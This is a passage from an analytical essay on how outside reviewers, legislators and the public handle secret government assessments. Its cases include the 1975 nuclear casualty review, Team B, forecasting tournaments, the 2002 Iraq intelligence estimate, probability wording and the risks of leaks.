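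The weather matters almost as much. In one of the attacks the Pentagon studied, total casualties were three times higher with typical March winds than with June winds, largely because the fallout drifted over different cities. Drell and von Hippel analyzed an attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. If the wind averaged 20 miles an hour, fallout could kill people indoors as far away as the Illinois-Indiana border. At 60 miles an hour, the lethal zone would reach Virginia.

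Shelter matters because radiation becomes lethal over a fairly narrow range of doses, measured in rems, a unit of biological harm. The Pentagon assumed that a dose of 450 rems kills half the people who receive it within a few days. Suppose the dose outside a house is 1,200 rems. An average single-storey house lets in about a third of the radiation, so someone inside receives 400 rems and has a slightly better than even chance of living. If the house lets in twice as much, the dose is 800 rems and the person will probably die.

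The Pentagon had assumed that about 60% of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, that the rest would be in something like an average house, and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. When its analysts halved the protection, deaths rose by more than half. The 30-day assumption was also optimistic, because many families would have gone out to look for water within four days. If fallout lands ten hours after an explosion, about 40% of its total radiation dose is still to come after four days.

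If the effects of these changes in burst height, wind and shelter multiplied, they would raise the death toll by a factor of about 18. The real increase would be smaller, because multiplying them counts some deaths more than once. Still, the single figure of 800,000 did not show the senators how much it depended on the assumptions behind it.

Outsiders could check most of this without secret information. The government had published a handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons in 1957, and anyone could look up the winds or work out how much radiation a basement blocks. According to Schlafly's *Schlesinger's Scenario*, the hearing became public within months. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the panel's report and the recalculation in *Analyses of effects of limited nuclear warfare*. In September 1975 von Hippel and two colleagues gave the senators an independent analysis.

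Nobody knows how accurate the new figures are, because no such attack has happened. They may still be too low, because the Pentagon left out later cancers and the collapse of food supplies and medical care. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the committee wrote that the review had "led to substantially improved analyses" by the Pentagon. The committee had asked for the review, but its judgment is reasonable, because the new estimates covered attacks that a Soviet planner might actually have considered and showed how the toll varied.

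### Team B

In 1976 outsiders reviewed secret estimates of Soviet nuclear forces, with a worse result. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent people from outside the intelligence agencies, believed national intelligence estimates underrated Soviet weapons. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to authorise a rival analysis of the same evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed.

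The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes the exercise. The outsiders, known as Team B, formed three groups with access to the intelligence agencies' data. Two examined technical questions. The third, under Richard Pipes of Harvard, examined Soviet aims and concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

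The board had some reason to complain. Senator Malcolm Wallop pointed out that the official analysts had first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. When the Soviet Union caught up, they said it was unlikely to build many more, but it did. They then said it would not try for decisive superiority. After two mistakes in the same direction, it was sensible to ask whether this prediction was wrong too.

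On that last point, however, the official analysts seem to have been right. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, examined the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. They show that Soviet planners put most of their effort into missiles that could survive an attack and be fired afterwards. Podvig found nothing to suggest that the planners aimed to strike the United States first, although he does not claim that the Soviet programme was benign.

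Podvig also checked a numerical estimate against Soviet figures. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half its warheads would land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile. Before Team B, American intelligence put the radius for the newest Soviet missiles at about 470 metres. Team B challenged this, and later estimates generally used about 400. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700. The official estimate had already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and the error grew after the outsiders' review.

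To see why this matters, suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 400 metres. If warheads scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of success is

1 − 0.5^((400 / r)²)

where r is the accuracy radius. The chance is 50% if r is 400 metres, 39% if it is 470 and only 23% if it is 650. Anyone using the lower estimate would think each Soviet warhead was about twice as dangerous to an American silo as it really was.

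Podvig says that the change from 470 to 400 metres was not very significant on its own. American analysts made a larger mistake soon afterwards, when they estimated a radius of 220 to 280 metres for the next Soviet missiles, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. Together, the two errors led American intelligence to credit the Soviet force with an ability to destroy silos that it barely reached ten years later, in 1991. Fear of Soviet superiority, which came only partly from Team B, helped justify a large American build-up of nuclear weapons.

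Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing bad habits in the CIA, such as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. The CIA's analysts may have had this weakness, but a reviewer who correctly points it out can still be wrong about what Soviet leaders thought.

### Why the two reviews turned out differently

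The members of Team B were experts and had more access to secrets than the scientists who reviewed the Pentagon's casualty figures seem to have needed. But the advisory board, which already believed the official estimates were too mild, helped choose them. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the make-up of the group on Soviet objectives had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the whole exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to produce a bleaker estimate.

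Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a rival team is supposed to argue the other side. If someone had set one up in 1962, he wrote, its members might have been people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier and mistaken fear that the Soviet Union was ahead. This is a good defence of having an advocate, but somebody has to judge between the advocate and the official analysts, and Team B had no such judge. The agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, which was a poor way to find out who was right.

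The senators who asked for the casualty review weren't neutral either. They suspected from the start that the figure was too low. Their suspicion did less harm because the panel asked questions that the Pentagon could answer by running its calculation again. If the panel had exaggerated the effect of wind, the new results would have shown it. Pipes's group asked what Soviet leaders wanted, which no available calculation could settle.

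The public could not judge the argument because Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), was Top Secret. Parts of the argument leaked to newspapers in a form the Senate committee called "garbled". Podvig's check came more than 30 years later, when Soviet documents had become available.

The Senate committee thought Team B's two technical groups had been much more useful than the one on objectives, with real give-and-take on both sides. But one of the technical questions was missile accuracy, and the official estimate of it got worse. The committee had chosen not to decide whose estimates were correct. Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is true. He was right, although the Soviet documents later counted against the team he was defending.

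### Cleared analysts and public volunteers

A forecasting tournament let researchers avoid this problem, because they knew within months who had been right. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid teams of academics to forecast world events. The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers from the public, who had no access to secrets and mostly used news reports and search engines.

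Over the four years, the forecasters answered about 500 questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each question had a deadline and an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. Forecasters gave a probability for each question and could change it whenever they liked.

The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the error is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so the score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. The rule rewards people for giving the probability they believe, because confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

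Meanwhile, intelligence employees with clearances were forecasting many of the same events on a classified prediction market, where people trade on what they think will happen and the price serves as the group's forecast. In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in The Washington Post that the project's best volunteers, called superforecasters, had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. Seth Goldstein and colleagues later compared the project's combined forecasts with the classified market's on more than a hundred shared questions and found the project's about a third more accurate.

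The result is impressive, but the comparison did not test ordinary intelligence reports. The employees traded voluntarily alongside their normal jobs, while the project trained its volunteers, put many of them in teams and gave more weight to those with good records. These methods probably explain some of the gap, and analysts with secret information might have forecast better than the volunteers if they had used them too. The comparison shows that access to secrets does not guarantee a better forecast, at least on questions that newspapers cover.

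The result is much harder to apply to catastrophes. Suppose the true chance that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic is 0.5% a year. One forecaster says 0.5% every year, and another says 0.05%. The second gets the better score in any year without such a pandemic, and there is about a 95% chance that ten years will pass without one. The forecaster who underestimated the danger tenfold will therefore probably have the better score after ten years.

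Forecasters on the short questions could also learn from their mistakes, sometimes within weeks, but nobody gets that kind of practice with nuclear war. The decisive evidence about a laboratory may be one technician's account of a broken air filter, which no volunteer could find with a search engine.

Volunteers could still help by forecasting parts of the problem, such as whether inspectors will visit the laboratory this year or whether the government will report another infection among its staff. Analysts could then use those forecasts in the larger estimate. But no tournament could have corrected the figure of 800,000 deaths, because only a nuclear attack could test its accuracy.

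### The number of readers and the kind of readers

Adding readers helps correct an error only if they can find it and do not all share the assumption behind it. Suppose each reader has a one in ten chance of noticing a particular mistake. If ten readers work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If they all learned the subject from a textbook that contains the mistake, the chance stays close to one in ten no matter how many readers there are.

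The casualty estimate improved after a few senators and a small panel of scientists reviewed it. The senators suspected that the number was wrong but could not recalculate it, and the scientists might never have seen it if the senators had not asked. Team B had plenty of expertise, but its members agreed about Soviet aims before they started, so adding more people like them would not have helped.

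An official who wants to test the laboratory paper should therefore choose a few cleared virologists who disagree about how dangerous such laboratories are, and let someone who did not write the paper pick them. They would say which assumptions matter most and ask the analysts to redo the estimate with each one changed. The analysts should have to answer in writing. This can all happen in secret, as it did with the panel on spent nuclear fuel, whose dispute with its regulator was mostly about what to publish.

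Publication adds readers whom the official would never have thought to invite, including some who have run a laboratory but know nothing about espionage. They can check the parts of an estimate that rest on public evidence, such as how often staff in similar places become infected. If a conclusion depends on the technician, they can do little more than ask how much the estimate would change if the technician were wrong.

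## What legislators and the public understand from what they are given

Even if the virologists have checked the laboratory paper and its estimate is now sound, a senator with twenty minutes to read it could remember the wrong number, and a voter who sees only the public version might never learn that one agency disagreed.

The best-documented case of such misunderstanding involves the October 2002 national intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. Officials wrote a secret version for Congress and another for the public, and enough of the secret version is now public for outsiders to compare the two.

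### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

In September 2002, a month before a vote on war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked CIA director George Tenet for an estimate. The agencies wrote it in a few weeks, although such papers commonly take months. Congress received 92 classified pages that opened with a short summary, the key judgments. On 4 October the CIA published a 28-page white paper. Officials had started it in May at the request of the National Security Council and later merged it with parts of the estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

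The government released the secret summary in 2003, as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). It differs from the public *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) on several points:

| Subject | Secret summary | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess" that Iraq has started again, with mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX | Iraq has started again, "probably including" those four agents |
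| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information, but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagrees and thinks their main role is reconnaissance | Probably for spreading biological agents, according to "most analysts" |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department thinks they probably are not, and the State Department's analysts suspect artillery rockets | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium, but some think they are for conventional weapons |
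| Attacks on the United States | Iraq seems to be holding back for now, but would probably try if it feared an attack that threatened the regime | Iraq could quickly make biological weapons for use "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by cutting caveats from the white paper on Iraq's weapons. The committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the changes all made Iraq seem more dangerous. He was nearly right, but the white paper also weakened one claim by adding "probably" to the list of chemical agents.

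A reader of the white paper could tell that somebody disagreed about the drones and the tubes, but not who. This matters because the Air Force was mainly responsible for analysing drones, and the Energy Department had the government's best experts on nuclear technology. The phrase "most analysts" misleads readers about the balance of opinion when the best-informed agency dissents.

The official who wrote the white paper told the committee that he had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for reasons of style. He said he had not known whether the paper would go out in the name of the intelligence agencies or of the whole government, in which case "we" would make no sense. The committee was not persuaded. According to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004), the committee pointed out that a 1998 white paper had expressed doubt without using "we". A committee aide said that neither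 Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who had added the words about the homeland.

Legislators who had the secret version protested, and Tenet released more of that version four days after the white paper, shortly before the vote. The public then learned that the CIA thought Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons unless American military action provoked it. By then President Bush had told the country in a televised speech that Iraq could give such weapons to terrorists "on any given day".

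But even with every caveat restored, the white paper would have misled people about the main point. Both it and the secret estimate stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and both were wrong. The Senate committee found that the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004).

### How many legislators read it

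Six senators are usually said to have read beyond the estimate's five-page summary. The figure comes from a 2004 Washington Post article, reproduced by OODA Loop (2004). Congressional aides responsible for the copies, which were kept in two guarded vaults on Capitol Hill, said that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary.

Three years later, The Hill contacted the senators who had voted on the war and published the results in *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Twenty-two said they had read the full report. The offices of 38 said the senator had not read it or could not remember, and most of the others did not reply. A former intelligence staffer was certain that fewer than ten had read it.

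Nobody can now check these numbers. The Post reportedly relied on logs that senators had to sign, but a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman told The Hill that no record existed of who had read the estimate. A former chief counsel wrote in The Washington Post (2004) that in her time a docket sheet showed who had entered the secure room. Even a complete log would not show who had read the estimate, because a senator could sign in and only reread the summary.

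Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that fewer than 22 senators had read the estimate, because by 2007 it was embarrassing to admit not having read it. The count of six may be too low. Democrats held the majority on the 17-member Intelligence Committee, and all but one of them recalled reading the estimate, which makes at least eight readers. Some of them may have misremembered, or they may have read a copy that the aides did not guard. Even if 22 is right, more than three-quarters of the Senate voted without having read the full text.

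The five-page summary was better than its reputation, though, because it included the dissents from the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department. It left out a dispute about uranium. On page 24 the analysts described a foreign report that Niger planned to send several tons of uranium to Iraq. The State Department's view that such claims were "highly dubious" was on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. Someone who read the first third of the estimate carefully might therefore have been worse informed on this question than someone who read only the summary.

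Many members of Congress relied on briefings. John Kerry said he read only the summary because senior officials had briefed him personally and he "got it from them straight". Hillary Clinton also relied on briefings, according to PolitiFact. Briefings save time, but the briefer chooses what to leave out, and several of these briefers were arguing for the war.

It is unclear whether the vote would have changed if more senators had read the estimate. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, found it full of dissent and minority opinions and said that reading it led him to vote against the war. Patrick Leahy said much the same. Pat Roberts also read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. Russ Feingold had looked at a draft in a closed hearing, but said it was the briefings that had left him unconvinced. Most of those who said they had read it were Democrats, and many sat on the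 Intelligence Committee, so comparing their votes with other senators' votes would not isolate the effect of reading it.

### Does the word "secret" make people believe more?

A legislator who reads a classified assessment may trust it too much because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether people take secrecy as a sign of quality, in three experiments that kept the text the same and changed only the label.

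In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played the part of a State Department adviser. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians and said, on a scale from one to five, whether the United States should support him. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were secret and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. Average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were, according to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account reposted on a forum. The difference is about an eighth of the scale's range.

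*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) describes a second experiment, in which 56 students each read two real policy papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. The State Department had argued for stopping the sale and the National Security Council had argued against stopping it. The researchers described only one of the papers as formerly classified. On a scale from one to eleven, students rated the quality of the "secret" paper at 7.46 on average and the public one at 6.93.

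That gap is small and seems to have come from only one of the papers. The National Security Council's paper scored about 8 when labelled secret and 6.89 when labelled public. If the two groups of students were equal in size, the State Department's paper must have scored about 7 under either label. With so few students this could be chance, but it suggests the label's effect depends on the document.

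In the third experiment, people read a real 1978 National Security Council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some that it had been secret and others that it had always been public. Those told it had been secret found it more accurate, useful and important, and judged the council's decisions wiser. The researchers described this result in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* without giving figures.

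A commenter on Richey's article, signing as Dick Heuer, objected that nobody can call a preference for secrets a bias without showing that public information is more likely to be correct. Someone who reads that a foreign politician is a crook can't check it, and might reasonably suppose that a spy knows more than a newspaper. This argument is weaker for the third experiment, where people also rated decisions based on secret information as wiser. An official who acts on a secret memo may have better information but still use it badly.

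Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments or tried them on legislators. Members of Congress see classified papers often, so the label might influence them less than it influenced the Colorado students, or they might have learned to rely on it. In *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, an article in a CIA journal, Mercado (2005) complained that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume secrets are superior, but he was drawing on what he had seen at work and arguing for more use of public sources. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 intelligence analysts, but on codes for the reliability of a source, not on classification labels.

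If the effect is real, it could distort how a committee reads the laboratory paper. The senators might spend their hour on the technician's secret account of broken equipment, even though a published survey of how often laboratory staff become infected may be better evidence of the chance of an outbreak.

The public can also be swayed by secrets it never sees. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) describes two survey experiments on how people react when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret. These partial disclosures can raise support for military action, because people infer that the policy is working. Similarly, an official who says that a laboratory is under control, but that he can't explain why, may get more trust than he deserves.

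### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible for the estimate, what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was surprised, because he and his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean that an attack was much less likely.

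Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) that one had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. They had argued over the text and agreed on a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. A later estimate, issued the same year as the first, repeated the phrase.

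Kent drew up a table that gave each phrase a range of odds, and urged analysts never to put an adjective in front of "possible". Some colleagues liked the idea, but others laughed at it. The opponents he called "poets" thought numbers gave language a false precision. Kent admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will take a general impression from a sentence however carefully someone has defined the words.

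A survey in another CIA study, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about many other terms. Kesselman (2008) studied 58 years of national intelligence estimates and found that analysts used such words inconsistently. The word they used most was "will", which expresses certainty.

The US intelligence agencies now have an official table much like Kent's. Since 2015, Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rulebook for their analysts, has given seven ranges, and the British government uses a similar set, including in its ecosystem assessment. These are some of them:

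| Phrase | Kent | US standard | British standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% or more |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | No exact match, but a "realistic possibility" is 40% to just under 50% |
| Unlikely or "probably not" | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Remote or "almost certainly not" | 2–12% | 1–5% | 5% or less |

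The United States and Britain use different standards for describing probability in intelligence assessments. A 42% chance is "unlikely" under the American standard and a "realistic possibility" under the British one, so an American senator and a British minister could read about the same danger and form quite different impressions.

The lowest range in the US standard for describing probability is the most important one for catastrophes, and the least helpful. The standard has no phrase for a chance below 1%, and it lets analysts describe both a 1% and a 5% chance of a pandemic as "remote". The 5% chance would justify spending roughly five times as much on prevention, but a legislator who hears "remote" will probably turn to other matters in either case.

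Defining the words helps only if readers see the definitions. Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, asked 924 people online to interpret sentences that used the American phrases. With no guidance, their answers matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the researchers put the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose to 66%, which still left about a third of answers outside the intended range. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference.

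Analysts could also state probabilities as numbers instead of words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018) took more than 800,000 forecasts from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won and rounded them into categories like the official ones. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the forecasters knew more than the categories could express. The questions had deadlines of months, though, and nobody knows whether analysts can tell a 2% chance of a pandemic from a 3% chance.

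The poets' worry is still partly justified here, because a reader who sees "2%" may think somebody measured it. Analysts can reduce that risk by adding a range and a sentence about the evidence, for example "about 2%, though 0.5% or 5% would not surprise us, because we have one source".

Kent treated "we believe" as another way to say "probably", and hoped that "we judge" would come to mean the same. On that reading and the odds in his table, cutting "we judge" from the Iraq white paper turned a three-in-four chance into a certainty, even if the editor cut it only for style. The analysts of 2002 had not attached a number to the phrase, so it is hard to know how much doubt they meant to express, and the editor may not have known either.

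### What a better format could fix

Presidents and ministers can get the whole text and order the analysts to explain it, but they are busy and may hear only a short briefing. Media Matters' *News outlets failed to note recent prewar intel revelations* (2005) quotes Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, as saying in November 2005 that what comes into the Oval Office is an effort to provide a consensus judgment. He thought dissenting opinions needed more visibility. A president who gets only the consensus could know less about a dispute between agencies than a senator who read five pages in a vault.

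Legislators may be allowed to read the full text, but they have to find the time to go and read it, often without their own staff or any notes to take away. The public has time and experts but lacks the evidence, and can't tell which doubts were removed. Tenet had resisted producing a classified estimate, but Congress demanded one, and Priest points out that the distortions in the white paper would have been much harder to detect without it for comparison.

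Better drafting could fix some of this with little extra work. The analysts could put each dissent right after the judgment it disputes, with the agency's name, its estimate and its reason. For the laboratory paper, they might write: "Most agencies put the chance of a pandemic from such an accident within ten years at about 5%. The Energy Department puts it at 0.5% because it doubts the main source." That takes fifteen seconds to read aloud to a president, and a senator can remember it without notes. In the public version, the analysts could keep both numbers but say only that the agencies disagree about the strength of the evidence.

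Officials who write the public version of an assessment should reuse the secret version's sentences wherever they can, so that any change in wording needs a reason. If a passage cannot be published, rewriting it is probably better than blacking it out. In two experiments, people who read documents with blacked-out passages were more likely to believe in a conspiracy than people who read the same documents without them.

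Layout helps much less when readers have no time or have already decided how to vote, and it cannot fix bad evidence. Roberts, who had read the estimate and voted for the war, said in 2004 that he doubted the war would have had enough votes if Congress had known what his committee had since discovered. His staff had learned it by spending a year studying the reports behind the estimate, which no senator had time to do in October 2002.

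## How each audience changes the risk of a leak

A senator with more time and help would understand the laboratory paper better, but she would also be one more person who might leak it. How much that matters depends largely on how many people already have the paper.

### Counting the readers

Suppose each of n readers has the same small chance, q, of leaking the paper, and they all decide independently. The formula for readers spotting a mistake applies here too, so the chance of at least one leak is

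1 − (1 − q)^n

The figures below use a q of 0.1%, which is purely illustrative.

| New readers | No officials have the paper | 20 officials have it | 1,000 officials have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0% | 63.2% |
| The Gang of Eight | 0.8% | 2.8% | 63.5% |
| A committee and its staff (40 people) | 3.9% | 5.8% | 64.7% |
| All 535 members of Congress | 41.4% | 42.6% | 78.5% |

If 1,000 officials have the paper, telling the Gang of Eight adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a leak. The increase is small because the eight affect the risk only if none of the officials would have leaked the paper, and the chance of that is 37%. Telling all of Congress adds a more substantial 15 points, but shortening the executive's distribution list can reduce the risk more than excluding Congress. With 100 officials and every member of Congress, the chance of a leak is 47%, compared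 with 63% for 1,000 officials and no legislators.

The objection is stronger for the most dangerous pages. Perhaps 1,000 officials read the paper's conclusions, but only 20 see the technician's reports. Showing those reports to the Gang of Eight would raise the chance of the reports leaking by about two-fifths, from 2.0% to 2.8%. Officials should therefore count the readers of each part of a paper separately.

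Readers' decisions to leak are correlated because they are all reacting to the same text. Suppose no reader would leak nine of every ten papers, but each has a 1% chance of leaking the tenth. The average q is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 535 legislators leaks a given paper is about 10%, rather than the 41% it would be if they decided independently. The chance is also about 10% for 1,000 officials, and adding the legislators barely raises it, because at least one official would almost certainly leak the tenth paper anyway.

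The number of readers can also change how likely each one is to leak. A leaker is harder to catch among 1,500 people than among 15, so each reader may feel safer talking to a reporter. But an analyst who thinks the president is ignoring her warning has less reason to call a newspaper if a congressional committee has already seen it.

### An attempt to measure the rate

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate q from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, bad forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He wanted to show that huge scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out.

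Grimes estimated a leak rate for each secret from the number of people and years involved, assuming that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the surveillance programme, he used 30,000 people and six years, and got about four leaks per million people a year. The rate for Tuskegee was almost the same. The rate for the FBI case, with 500 people over six years, was 60 times higher. If 1,000 people read a classified assessment, the lowest of these rates implies a 0.4% chance of a leak in a year and the highest about 22%.

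That range is too wide to help the official with the laboratory paper, and the numbers behind it are weak. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the science writer Martin Robbins (2017) points out that 30,000 was the agency's entire workforce. He thinks the number who knew might have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, the estimated rate would be about 100 times higher.

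Robbins also objects that Grimes included no secrets that were kept, which makes the estimated rate too high. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Grimes thought the true rate was probably higher than his estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate had quickly come out. But Watergate is another secret that wasn't kept, so using it as evidence also leaves out the secrets that were.

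Robbins also found a mathematical mistake. In the original model, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations and noted that the mistake did not affect his conclusions, which had assumed a constant number of people.

A more basic problem is that all three cases involved wrongdoing, which gives a troubled employee a reason to speak out. An assessment of a natural pandemic gives its readers less reason to feel guilty, although many of them might be tempted to leak a paper showing that the government had ignored a warning.

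### Who leaks

In 1988 a newspaper revealed that President Reagan had authorised covert action against Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama. A senior White House aide told Time that the incident proved "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee replied that reporters had questioned them about it before the committee was briefed. They accused the administration of leaking the story to make the committee look unreliable. The newspaper's editors said they had found sources in both Congress and the executive branch.

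The best-known count comes from the same committee. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), by a law professor who had worked at the State Department, reports that committee staff found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers in the first half of 1986 and attributed 9% of them to Congress. The committee's count is unpublished, and the committee had an interest in the result. In April 1986, its chairman had already blamed executive officials for most leaks, according to *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* (Engelberg, 1986).

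George Tenet, the former CIA director, put the executive's share of leaks even higher, at 95%, according to POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*. His figure is more persuasive than a senator's would be because he was blaming his own branch, but nobody seems to have published a count to support it.

Even if these shares are right, they do not show that an official is more likely to leak than a legislator, because many more people in the executive have access to secrets. Suppose Congress was responsible for 9% of the leaks in 1986 and the executive for the rest. If the executive had about ten times as many people with access, the two groups would have leaked at the same rate per person. If it had 100 times as many, each person with access in Congress would have been about ten times as likely to leak as one in the executive. A fair comparison would require knowing how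 many people in each group had read the kinds of papers that reporters wanted, and no such figure seems to exist.

Official records are not much help either. *Data Security Chief Cites Six Leaks in Three Years*, a 1980s newspaper article, describes an executive office that was supposed to receive a report of every deliberate leak. The office had counted six in three years, while a government study from the same period described leaks as a daily occurrence.

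Reporters and officials told Pozen that senior people leak far more than junior ones. Senior people know reporters, and they have policies to promote. A mid-1980s survey by researchers at Harvard's Kennedy School fits this account. Of the current and former senior officials who responded, 42% said they had at some point felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. Only half of those approached replied, though, and the researchers did not ask specifically about classified information. A study of Congress by the legal scholar Kathleen Clark suggests that members are also more likely than their staff to reveal secrets.

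If well-connected people are more likely to leak, limiting a briefing to the most senior people may reduce the risk less than the small number of readers suggests. The Gang of Eight are among the best-connected politicians in Washington. They may still be discreet, since a leak would be easy to trace to such a small group and would damage their relations with the president. Committee staff, whom officials often exclude first, may be less likely to talk than the members they work for. House staff who break security rules can lose their clearance and their job, according to the Congressional Research Service, whereas a member's main risk is an ethics investigation.

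POGO cites the prosecution of James Wolfe, a long-serving employee of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as evidence that staff will face consequences for leaks. The case is only partial evidence, because prosecutors charged Wolfe with lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, not with disclosing classified information.

Prosecutions of officials are rare too. Between 1917, when Congress passed the Espionage Act, and 2013, the government brought roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the press. Pozen argues that this is partly deliberate, because presidents and their advisers benefit from leaks, which let them test ideas and reach the public without taking responsibility. They therefore condemn leaking in general but tolerate most of it. The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) disagrees. He thinks legal, technological and political constraints better explain why the executive fails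 to stop leaks.

This dispute affects how an official should treat Congress. If Pozen is right, a president who wants fewer leaks can start by disciplining his own appointees, and cutting off legislators first would be odd. If Sagar is right, the president has few ways to make readers less likely to leak, so reducing their number becomes more attractive. The available data cannot settle whether legislators leak more than officials do, so an administration that treats Congress as the main danger is relying on an unproven claim.

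### The Gaither report and the missile gap

A leak does harm if it gives an adversary useful information, such as the technician's identity. A partial leak does a different kind of harm, because the public learns part of an assessment without the doubts or evidence needed to interpret it. Officials can sometimes repair the second harm by releasing more information, but they cannot take back what an adversary has learned.

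In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, President Eisenhower received a Top Secret report from a committee of scientists, businessmen and military experts, first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither. The committee warned that American civilians were poorly protected and that the country's nuclear forces were vulnerable to a Soviet attack, according to *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*. Its members had worked with a large group of advisers and a supporting staff, so many people outside the government knew its conclusions.

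On 20 December, Chalmers Roberts described the report and most of its recommendations in The Washington Post. Vice President Richard Nixon complained that the published accounts were far worse than the report itself. He saw little harm in releasing the recommendations but thought publishing the timetable would be dangerous. Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, strongly opposed publishing even a summary. Eisenhower refused to release the report.

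Some legislators had already heard much of the alarming material in confidence. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles)* (1957), Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, compared the report with what he had told a Senate subcommittee in late November. With exceptions that remain partly secret, he found that he had already told the senators everything significant in it about Soviet capabilities.

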